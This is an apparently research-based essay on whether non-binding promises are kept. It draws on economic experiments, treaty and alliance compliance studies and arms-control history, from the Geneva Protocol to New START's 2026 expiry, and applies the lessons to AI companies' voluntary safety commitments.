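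How people phrase a promise matters too. In a later experiment, reported in *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg 2008), players could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and they behaved much as players did without any messages. A standard contract clause may do just as little to make the parties feel morally bound, whatever its value in court.

### Promises to prevent a catastrophe

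In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether groups would cooperate to avoid a shared loss. They gave each student in groups of six €40 to keep or pay into a common fund over ten rounds. The students could not talk or make promises. If the fund fell short of €120, they risked losing everything they had kept. When the risk was 90%, only half the groups reached the target, although €20 from each student would have been enough. When the risk was 50%, one group in ten reached it, and when it was 10%, none did.

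*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which players could make promises. It put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten, without telling them that the game was about the climate. Each student could buy ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and made a non-binding pledge to buy a number of chips, and everyone saw these figures.

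Some groups knew that the threshold was 150. For others, a spinning wheel set it anywhere between 100 and 200 after they had bought their chips. The researchers also made the size of the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20.

| What the players knew | Average chips pledged per group | Average chips bought per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
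| Threshold only | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who didn't know the threshold promised slightly more than those who did, but delivered about half of what they promised. Among players who knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Two of their groups still failed, each because one player bought far fewer chips than promised.

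The costs explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is 150 and all ten players have pledged 15 chips each. Those chips cost a player €6 and pay back €0.75, so breaking the pledge saves at most €5.25. But it leaves the group short of the threshold, which costs that player €15. As Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

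If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, buying one more chip cuts the risk by at most one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the €0.05 payment, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together. So each player would rather not buy expensive chips but wants the others to, and a large pledge costs nothing and can encourage them to. Each player would have gone home with €30 if everyone had bought every chip, but only €16 if nobody had bought any.

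Better information helps only if it narrows the range enough. If the range is *R* chips wide, a chip is worth €0.05 + €15/*R* to its buyer, so the expensive chips pay for themselves only when *R* is below about 16. Cutting the range from 100 chips to 50 would not be nearly enough. Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around it.

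### Why AI resembles the uncertain threshold

Nobody knows how capable an AI model must be before someone could cause a catastrophe with it, or before it could cause one by itself. A developer that skips a safety test to beat a rival will probably face no bad consequences, and can hope that the danger is still some way off. It keeps all the profit and bears only a small part of the added risk, like the student who doesn't buy a €1 chip. The students knew the odds, but experts on AI can't agree on them, and experiments suggest that this kind of ignorance makes cooperation even harder.

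Safety frameworks are partly an attempt to supply the missing threshold. But the company chooses the levels of ability at which it will act, and no natural penalty enforces these levels, since passing one doesn't cause a disaster the way falling short of 150 chips caused a loss. Similarly, Barrett and Dannenberg think climate negotiators wanted scientists to determine the threshold because one that politicians had picked would not be credible.

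People can keep a promise under more uncertainty when they stand to lose more. If the students had stood to lose €95 or more instead of €15, expensive chips would have been worth buying even with a range of 100, provided that the others had bought enough to reach that range. So the head of an AI company who believes that AI might kill everyone has a selfish reason to keep a safety promise. They lose that reason if they think the danger is imaginary or that a rival will cause the disaster anyway. It also doesn't apply to promises about surveillance, which mostly harms other people.

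The game may be more forgiving than AI development in one respect. The players' chips are added together, so a generous player can make up for a stingy one, whereas a single reckless AI developer might cause a catastrophe no matter how careful the others are.

### Letting players criticise each other

Under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, countries set their own targets and then review each other's progress. AI companies do something similar when they publish safety frameworks for outsiders to criticise. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this approach on 195 students in groups of five. The threshold for catastrophe was somewhere between 50 and 100 chips, and a catastrophe cost each player €20. In most groups the students graded one another on the German school scale, some after pledging, some halfway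 through buying chips and some at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's pay.

Students who were going to grade each other generally set higher targets and pledged more, but this had little effect on what they gave. Groups that graded at the end did best. They bought 19% more chips than groups without grades, and their average risk of catastrophe was 62% instead of 84%. This could easily be luck, because with only ten groups of each kind, a difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in nine.

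The timing of the grades also changed what students rewarded. Those who graded before anyone had bought chips gave better grades for large pledges, because they had nothing else to judge. Those who graded at the end gave lower grades to people who had pledged a lot and given little. A scorecard that rates AI companies on their published policies has the same problem as the early grades, because it judges what companies promise rather than what they do.

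One or two selfish players were usually enough to ruin a group. Of the eleven groups that bought at least 75 chips, only one had a player who gave five or fewer in the first stage. The six worst groups averaged between one and two such players, and when the others saw this, they cut back as well. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, an experiment on a similar game, likewise found that communication helped cooperative players persevere but had no effect on committed free riders.

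### From students to companies and governments

In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, 79% of the participants who made a promise kept it, although doing so cost them $4. Nobody knows how many would have kept it if it had cost them $4 million, let alone if it had meant losing a war, because experimenters can't afford to test stakes that high.

People might also behave well because they know a researcher will see what they do. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes how Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment was repeated with a double-blind procedure, meant to stop participants from worrying about what the experimenters would think of them. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, so this worry probably isn't why people kept their promises. Detection is a bigger problem, because the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's games saw exactly what everyone had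 given, which is far more than a supplier to a military network can count on seeing.

Behaviour in these games seems to carry over into ordinary life. Ostrom cites a study of Brazilian fishers by Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt, in which those who gave more in an experiment also used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape. But each fisher, like nearly all the students, decided alone. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) came a little closer to real politics by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. The strategies that did best were extortionate, which means giving too little and leaving others to make up the shortfall.

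People in an organisation can also shift the guilt for a broken promise onto others. An engineer who helps to break a company's promise can blame the board, which can blame the shareholders. But the engineer's colleagues might resign over it or tell a newspaper, a pressure that a student who breaks a promise in a laboratory doesn't face.

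## Statistical studies of treaties and alliances

Governments have recorded their promises in more than 250,000 treaties, with far more at stake than any experimenter could offer. Researchers have used these treaties to study whether a written promise changes what a state does. The main difficulty is that states choose which treaties to join, so those that sign may be the ones that would have behaved well anyway.

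### Why a high compliance rate proves little

Suppose a group of states accepts 100 obligations. Ninety require only what the states would have done anyway, and the states keep all of them. The other ten require a real sacrifice, and the states keep five. Compliance is 95% overall, but only 50% for the obligations that required a change in behaviour.

In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally comply with treaties for reasons that have little to do with punishment. They blamed most breaches on ambiguous wording, on governments that lacked the means to comply, and on social or economic changes beyond anyone's control. To reduce breaches, they favoured financial and technical help, better ways to settle disputes, and more openness about what each state is doing.

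Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but doubt that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may be choosing easier pieces, and governments may likewise comply because they choose easier treaties.

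Downs and colleagues call a treaty's difficulty its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They show why depth matters with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from keeping the deal, so deterring cheating takes a longer punishment. At an interest rate of 5%, threatening to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even threatening to end it forever can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

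The examples Downs and colleagues give mostly fit their argument. Most of the reductions in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. In trade, governments made deeper cuts to trade barriers and strengthened enforcement at the same time. Under the old trade agreement, a country could veto a ruling against itself, and members authorised retaliation only once. When they set up the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, they made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected. The exceptions include deep cuts in missiles at the end of the Cold War, though Downs and colleagues suspect that the Soviet Union's transformation explains those cuts better than the treaties do.

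This shows only that a high compliance rate can't prove that deep promises will be kept without enforcement. As Downs and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that such promises always need enforcement.

### Whether signing changes behaviour

To measure what a treaty does, researchers need to know how its members would have behaved without it. Suppose that states outside a treaty do some forbidden thing in a share *n* of years, and that members do it in a share *s*. Let *c* be the share in which the members would have done it had they never joined. Then

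*n* − *s* = (*c* − *s*) + (*n* − *c*).

The left-hand side is the observed gap between the two groups. The first bracket is the effect of the treaty, and the second is the difference that would have existed without the treaty. Nobody can observe *c*, so researchers have to estimate it.

The best-known dispute about such an estimate concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts it promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners. Records for up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997 show that signatories restricted these payments in 26% of yearly observations and other countries did so in 76%. If signatories would have restricted them 40% of the time without signing (an invented figure), signing would account for 14 points of the 50-point gap.

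Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that signing Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict current-account payments, after allowing for measurable differences such as economic growth. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) argues that this estimate is still too high. Among countries that eventually signed, the proportion with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before they did so. The IMF usually waited until a country had removed most of its restrictions before urging it to sign. Comparing signatories with other countries can therefore overstate the treaty's effect, because the countries that chose to sign were often already removing their restrictions.

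Some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, are hard to measure. Von Stein therefore used a statistical model that estimates the decision to sign together with later behaviour, and lets unmeasured influences affect both. The unmeasured influences that made countries more likely to sign also made them less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein concluded that the legal promise itself did little to constrain countries, and estimated its effect at about 13 points in the case where Simmons had found 27.

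Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that are already willing to comply and constrain them once they sign. A government that intends to comply may later be tempted to break the treaty, and having signed gives it more to lose if it does. A country might also remove its restrictions because it is about to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused the improvement that came before signing.

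They also found that selection explained little of the fall from 27 points to 13. When they removed only the correction for selection from von Stein's model, the estimate was about 16 points. Most of the fall came from other choices, especially how the model accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions. An effect of 13 points also isn't obviously small. In one version of the figures, signing lowered a country's chance of reintroducing restrictions from 24% to 11%.

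Simmons and Hopkins then paired countries that signed with similar ones that didn't, matching them on their past restrictions and on signs of political will such as openness to foreign capital. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 points to 43, so the treaty probably had some effect, but it could be slight or very large. Matching also can't correct for unmeasured differences between countries, which was von Stein's original worry.

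### What hundreds of studies found together

Article VIII is one clause of one treaty. Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, gathered every statistical evaluation of a treaty that they could find. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, they went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 evaluations. They combined the results of the 82 better ones.

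Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Some may even have done harm. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably led to more child labour. That result needs caution because almost every country has ratified the convention, which leaves researchers very few non-members to compare with members.

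Of the features that drafters can change, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. The review's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, counts legal penalties, fines and also "naming and shaming", which needs no court, as enforcement. Treaties that worked seem to have done so more by changing what governments regarded as normal than through slow legal processes.

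Combining studies doesn't remove the selection problem in each of them. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Or negotiators may insist on penalties where they expect the most cheating, which would make enforcement look less effective than it is. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017) give a reason to take the first possibility seriously. In *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, they argue that democratic leaders may avoid joining a binding environmental treaty because they expect voters to punish them for breaking it.

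### Promises to go to war

A state that keeps a promise to defend an ally can lose thousands of lives, so alliances are a hard test of whether states keep their word. Published estimates of how often they do range from about a quarter to three quarters of the time.

Two studies from around 1980 found that states honoured their alliances in only 27% and 23% of cases, but they measured only whether a state joined its ally's war. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Leeds, Long and Mitchell checked whether states did what each treaty required. Many treaties applied only to a particular enemy or region, and some required an ally only to consult or stay neutral. Judged by those terms, states honoured their alliances 74.5% of the time. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, for example, required the United States to respond only if the aggression was communist, so the United States didn't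 break the treaty by staying out of the war when India attacked Pakistan in 1971.

Leeds and colleagues' data stopped at the end of the Second World War. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found that states had honoured only 50% of their commitments, and 41% of promises of defence. The rate differed sharply between the periods before and after 1945. Chiba and colleagues, in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, have since revised the data again. By their count, states fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances that were tested by war over two centuries. They also found that multilateral alliances became less reliable after 1945, but a small number of closely related cases accounts for the decline.

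All these figures leave out the alliances that deterred every attack. Suppose there are 80 solid alliances, which the allies would always honour, and 20 shaky ones, which they would honour 40% of the time. Aggressors can often tell which is which, so they attack members of only two solid alliances but ten shaky ones. The allies then honour six of the twelve, and reliability appears to be 50%. If every alliance had faced a war, reliability would have been 88%.

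Storm (2023) raises this objection in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for Norway's defence research institute, after noticing that the newer data record no case of the United States honouring an alliance since 1945. The data also count an alliance as honoured only if the ally enters the war. In 1958 the United States gave Taiwan military support against China without going to war, and Storm questions whether that was a violation.

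A promise can also seem more reliable than it is if it is never tested. In a guest post for the website Political Violence at a Glance, Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies look like more dependable allies mainly because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where no one calls on them to fight.

Even by the lower estimates, states often go to war when a promise requires it. Many presumably had their own reasons to fight, since states tend to ally with countries whose survival matters to them. But the estimate of 74.5% is high in large part because some promises are narrow. For example, a state that has promised only to consult its ally can keep its word without fighting, even if the ally loses the war.

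### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The most encouraging statistics about security come from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu published the leading study in 2016. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that they estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with otherwise similar non-members. Members had an estimated 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members.

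Of 13 statistical studies that CSIS lists, six linked the treaty with less proliferation, and seven had mixed results or found no significant link. So few countries have sought nuclear weapons that reclassifying one or two can change a study's result, and historians often disagree about when a secret programme began.

CSIS also doubts that statistics can ever settle the matter, because very different countries join. One may never have wanted the bomb. Another may have wanted it but given in to pressure from its allies. In a third, a later government may regret that its predecessor signed, but not dare expel the inspectors because that would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains only the last two, and both have good reason to pose as the first. Even so, Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse their finding.

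Joining the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty may be a sacrifice even for a country with no interest in the bomb. Herzog (2025) points out in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* that renouncing nuclear weapons has drawbacks for every state, because none can foresee what threats it will face. Most states have renounced them anyway. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, only North Korea has withdrawn in some fifty years, and no country has built a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its inspections.

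The NPT is therefore evidence against the view that states keep only easy promises. But states also have reasons to comply besides their promise, because inspectors look for violations and other states have imposed sanctions or threatened force.

### From states to companies

Companies, unlike states, have a government above them that can fine them or shut them down. Rechtschaffen (2000) reviewed the enforcement of American environmental law and found that deterrence works on companies and that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions. This supports the idea that AI companies would obey enforced laws, but it is a poor guide to whether they would keep voluntary commitments, since there is usually no fine for breaking them.

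Many businesses have also joined voluntary environmental codes, which often require them to set up internal systems for managing pollution (Potoski and Prakash 2004, *The Regulation Dilemma*). Companies that were already fairly clean may find these codes the easiest to join. Similarly, an AI company that promises to test its models for dangerous abilities may have been testing them for years. A change in the company's behavior after the promise is therefore better evidence that the promise restrained it than compliance alone, especially if keeping the promise delayed a product or lost a customer.

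Researchers can't yet use the methods applied to treaties to tell whether promises restrain AI developers. The dispute over Article VIII drew on 3,100 yearly observations. By contrast, only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and most of their commitments are a few years old. Researchers would also struggle to find a company that resembles Anthropic or OpenAI in every important way but made no promises.

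Trade treaties are probably too hopeful a model for a company's contract with a government. When one country breaks a trade agreement, exporters in another lose money and press their own government to retaliate. Human rights treaties are closer to a contract that bans surveillance, because the people harmed are usually the offending government's own citizens. Other governments lose little when such a treaty is broken, as does the supplier when its contract is broken, so they have little reason to punish the breach.

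The alliance studies suggest that a contract both sides have kept so far may not be restraining either of them. In peacetime a defence ministry may never want to do what the contract forbids, and so never break it. Drafters can also make breaches rarer by writing in so many exceptions that hardly anything counts as one.

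## Arms-control agreements that relied on promises

Statistics can suggest how often states keep their promises, but archives, memoirs and defectors' accounts are better evidence of why a particular government kept or broke one. Arms control is the closest precedent for promises about a dangerous technology, because the parties were powerful, a breach could do enormous harm and no court could enforce the agreements. Nobody could check what the parties to some of these agreements were doing, while other agreements were broken openly and nobody was able or willing to punish the breach.

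### Poison gas and the fear of retaliation

In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states promised not to use poison gas or germs in war. They could still make and store both, and the protocol did not provide for inspectors. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate with gas against anyone who had used it, which turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first.

Italy broke the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on gas warfare ten years later. Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the protocol by December 1935, when Italian aircraft began dropping mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers. Foreign doctors and journalists reported the attacks, and Emperor Haile Selassie described them to the League of Nations in person. The League had already imposed trade sanctions over the invasion, but they left out oil, which Italy badly needed. It lifted the sanctions in July 1936. Japan, which had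 signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas widely in China after invading in 1937.

The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War had large stocks of gas but hardly used them against each other. Each side had made sure that the other expected retaliation. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet defence commissar, announced that the Soviet Union would respect the ban but was "fully prepared" to use such weapons on an aggressor's own soil. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet leaders thought this a gross indiscretion, because Voroshilov had admitted to having weapons that Soviet propaganda attributed only to capitalist states. But a threat to retaliate works only if the enemy knows about it. Germany had nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies had, but its experts wrongly believed that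 the Allies had them too.

Japan's conduct is probably the best evidence that retaliation mattered. It gassed Chinese troops, who could not reply in kind, but almost never used gas against American forces, and President Roosevelt had publicly threatened in 1942 to retaliate. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro has explained the restraint in Europe differently, arguing that most armies disliked gas and had never made it part of their plans. Whatever the reason, the restraint didn't extend to people who couldn't retaliate, and Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its camps.

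### A pause in nuclear testing

In autumn 1958 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They signed nothing, and each said it would hold off while the others did. Air samples would reveal a test in the atmosphere, but seismologists couldn't reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake.

Historians have found no secret full-scale tests from this period. But American scientists carried out experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which their government decided did not count as tests.

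The pause in nuclear testing ended openly. President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound, although it did not resume testing. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb a few weeks later. At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country would resume testing, and it did so almost at once. By early November the Soviet Union had carried out more than fifty tests, including the largest man-made explosion ever. A series like that takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing while their diplomats were still negotiating. The promise did not forbid preparation. The United States had prepared less and could not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962.

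In 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union tried again with a narrower promise. They agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect each other's tests, but continued testing underground. None of them has openly broken that treaty.

### The weapons programme behind the biological weapons ban

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without asking for anything in return. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, write that the United States gave up little. Nixon's scientific advisers considered germs slow, unreliable and unpredictable on a battlefield, and the country already had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Officials also worried that other countries could easily copy American biological weapons.

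Nixon's decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans states from developing, making or storing such weapons. The convention has no inspection system. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union was setting up what Zilinskas calls by far the world's largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. Kanatjan Alibekov, its deputy director, later told the US Congress that more than 60,000 people had worked on the programme in all. According to Chas (2022), defectors revealed that the Soviet military had mass-produced smallpox as a weapon.

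Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. But the West did not learn the programme's size until Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he described an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

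The two governments protested privately the following May. The people running the programme helped write the Soviet reply, and when Alibekov delivered it to the deputy foreign minister, the minister said he knew none of it was true. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Zilinskas notes that senior Russian officials have since gone back to denying it.

The Soviet Union's reasons for doing this are still partly a guess, because Russia keeps the documents secret. Zilinskas reconstructed them largely from the accounts of former Biopreparat scientists. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up with Western genetic engineering and saw that the military could supply it. He reportedly said that nobody in the party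 leadership would pay for new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The generals were receptive because they thought the United States was ahead in most military technology.

Nixon's advisers saw little use for germ weapons just as the Soviet biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov was promising to improve them. A government that gives up a weapon because it is weak may break its promise once a better version is possible. That risk may be greater with AI, because models improve much faster than germ weapons did.

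The United States may also have made Soviet suspicions worse. In a history summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe a covert American campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the country had a secret biological weapons programme. They call it "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to prove that the programme had ended.

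Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss a determined cheat but might expose the secrets of drug companies and its own defensive research. This is the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. Weeks later, the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb for defensive purposes. An inspector who found such a device would have struggled to tell whether it was a violation, because the convention allows defensive research.

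### The unverified cuts of 1991

The largest nuclear reductions of the Cold War era came from promises made in televised speeches. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on battlefields and at sea, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same but promised to go ahead regardless. The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar cuts eight days later, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, added more in January 1992. These pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, provided for no inspections, and either side could abandon them without telling the other.

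Both sides seem to have carried out most of what they announced. According to estimates in Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, the American stock of tactical weapons fell from 7,165 in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, and the Soviet, later Russian, stock fell from somewhere between 15,000 and 21,700 to 3,590. Even with the lowest Soviet starting figure, the two sides together cut about 17,000 weapons. But estimates of the Soviet starting stock differ by 6,700 weapons, more than the whole American reduction. American officials have since accused Russia of keeping some warheads it promised to destroy, and outsiders can't settle the question.

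Neither military gave up much that it wanted. A US Joint Staff study had found nuclear artillery shells expensive, troublesome and largely obsolete now that conventional weapons were so accurate. Bidgood and Revill report that many senior Soviet officials doubted Bush's sincerity and had to be persuaded, but the Soviet economy was in crisis, and one official calculated that the cuts would save 11 billion roubles. Both countries had also largely finished building up their arsenals.

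The weapons had become dangerous to their owners as well. In August 1991 plotters detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power, and for three days the US government was unsure who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Small nuclear weapons were scattered across a country that was breaking up, and anyone might get hold of them.

Critics say the cuts would have happened anyway. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that the Russian weapons were due for scrapping. If so, the promises mainly affected the timing, which mattered a great deal because the Soviet Union was three months from dissolving.

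George W. Bush's officials also wanted to make the next round of nuclear cuts without a treaty, and signed the Moscow Treaty of 2002 only because Russia insisted. Baker points out that the treaty had no verification of its own and that its limits officially applied for a single day. American intelligence thought Russia would probably comply anyway, because a larger arsenal cost too much to maintain.

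### Breaches in plain sight

Fifteen governments signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact in 1928, renouncing war as an instrument of national policy, and most other states soon joined. The pact set no penalties, and each state could judge for itself whether it was fighting in self-defence. When the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, Japan said it was defending itself. The United States refused to recognise the conquest, but Japan kept control of Manchuria.

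The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 mattered in the long run because it made conquest illegal. Prosecutors at Nuremberg used it against German leaders, and states have seized much less territory since 1945, though nuclear weapons and American power could also explain that decline. The Allies could punish violations of the pact only after winning a world war.

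Rivals can keep a limit for years if they all prefer it to an arms race. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. They agreed to build almost no new ones for ten years and scrapped dozens of ships, including some that were half finished. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. (Weight is easier to lie about, and some Italian and Japanese cruisers were well over the limit.)

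Historians usually attribute the success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty to the ruinous cost of the arms race it stopped. The treaty also banned new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, which left Japan secure in its own waters. But Japanese naval officers who found their country's smaller quota of battleships humiliating later prevailed over colleagues who thought that Japan could never outbuild the United States. After Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted a further treaty limiting cruisers in 1930, a nationalist shot him. Engineers at an AI company might pressure it to keep a promise, but insiders who resent a promise can also undermine it.

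Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty lawfully, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934. Nobody could make it stay, but the notice gave its rivals time to prepare. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty's limits expired.

### North Korea and Ukraine

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. According to Baker, the inspectors soon found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Detecting the undeclared plutonium was easier than stopping North Korea. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

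That deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium. Historians disagree about how much of the blame belongs to North Korean cheating and how much to American delays in delivering what was promised. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003, arguing that only one day remained of its earlier notice period. It tested a bomb in 2006. The United States had considered bombing the plutonium plants in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in and around Seoul. Sanctions made the country poorer, but its leaders evidently thought the bomb was worth the hardship.

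Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for promises. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained in Ukraine, although Moscow kept the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. If someone broke that promise, the signatories had to consult one another. American negotiators offered "assurances" instead of "guarantees" because "guarantees" might have suggested that American troops would come to Ukraine's defence.

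The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The Russian foreign minister didn't attend the consultations Ukraine requested in 2014, and President Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had produced a new state to which Russia had promised nothing. The United States and the United Kingdom imposed sanctions and later supplied Ukraine with large quantities of weapons, which made the breach more damaging to Russia but didn't reverse it.

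Ukraine had other reasons to give up the warheads, including money, reactor fuel and the difficulty of maintaining weapons it couldn't launch. But the exchange left it exposed because it could not get the warheads back if Russia ever broke its promises. An AI company makes the same kind of trade when it gives a government a permanent copy of a model in return for limits on its use.

### What inspectors added

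Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. START I, signed in 1991, applied similar inspections to long-range weapons, and New START replaced it in 2011. According to Baker, these three treaties set quotas of between 10 and 28 inspections a year. The inspectors mostly counted and measured missiles at sites the other side had declared, while each country used satellites to look for hidden ones. Baker finds no widely accepted case of either country trying the most serious violation, keeping strategic forces far above the limits.

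Inspections were only part of the reason the INF Treaty succeeded, since the Cold War was ending and both sides wanted smaller arsenals. Inspections also could not ensure that a treaty would last. INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. Withdrawal was its main penalty for what it considered a serious breach, but it also freed Russia from the treaty's limits.

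New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 18 inspections a year. In 2020, the American government's own report found both countries in full compliance, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. Inspections stopped that March because of the pandemic. Russia refused to let them resume in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine. It suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits.

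New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Putin had offered to respect the central limits for one more year if the United States did too. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and on the day the treaty expired he asked for a better one. American officials want a treaty that covers Russia's tactical weapons and China's growing arsenal, but China refuses to negotiate. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would observe the old limits only as long as the United States did.

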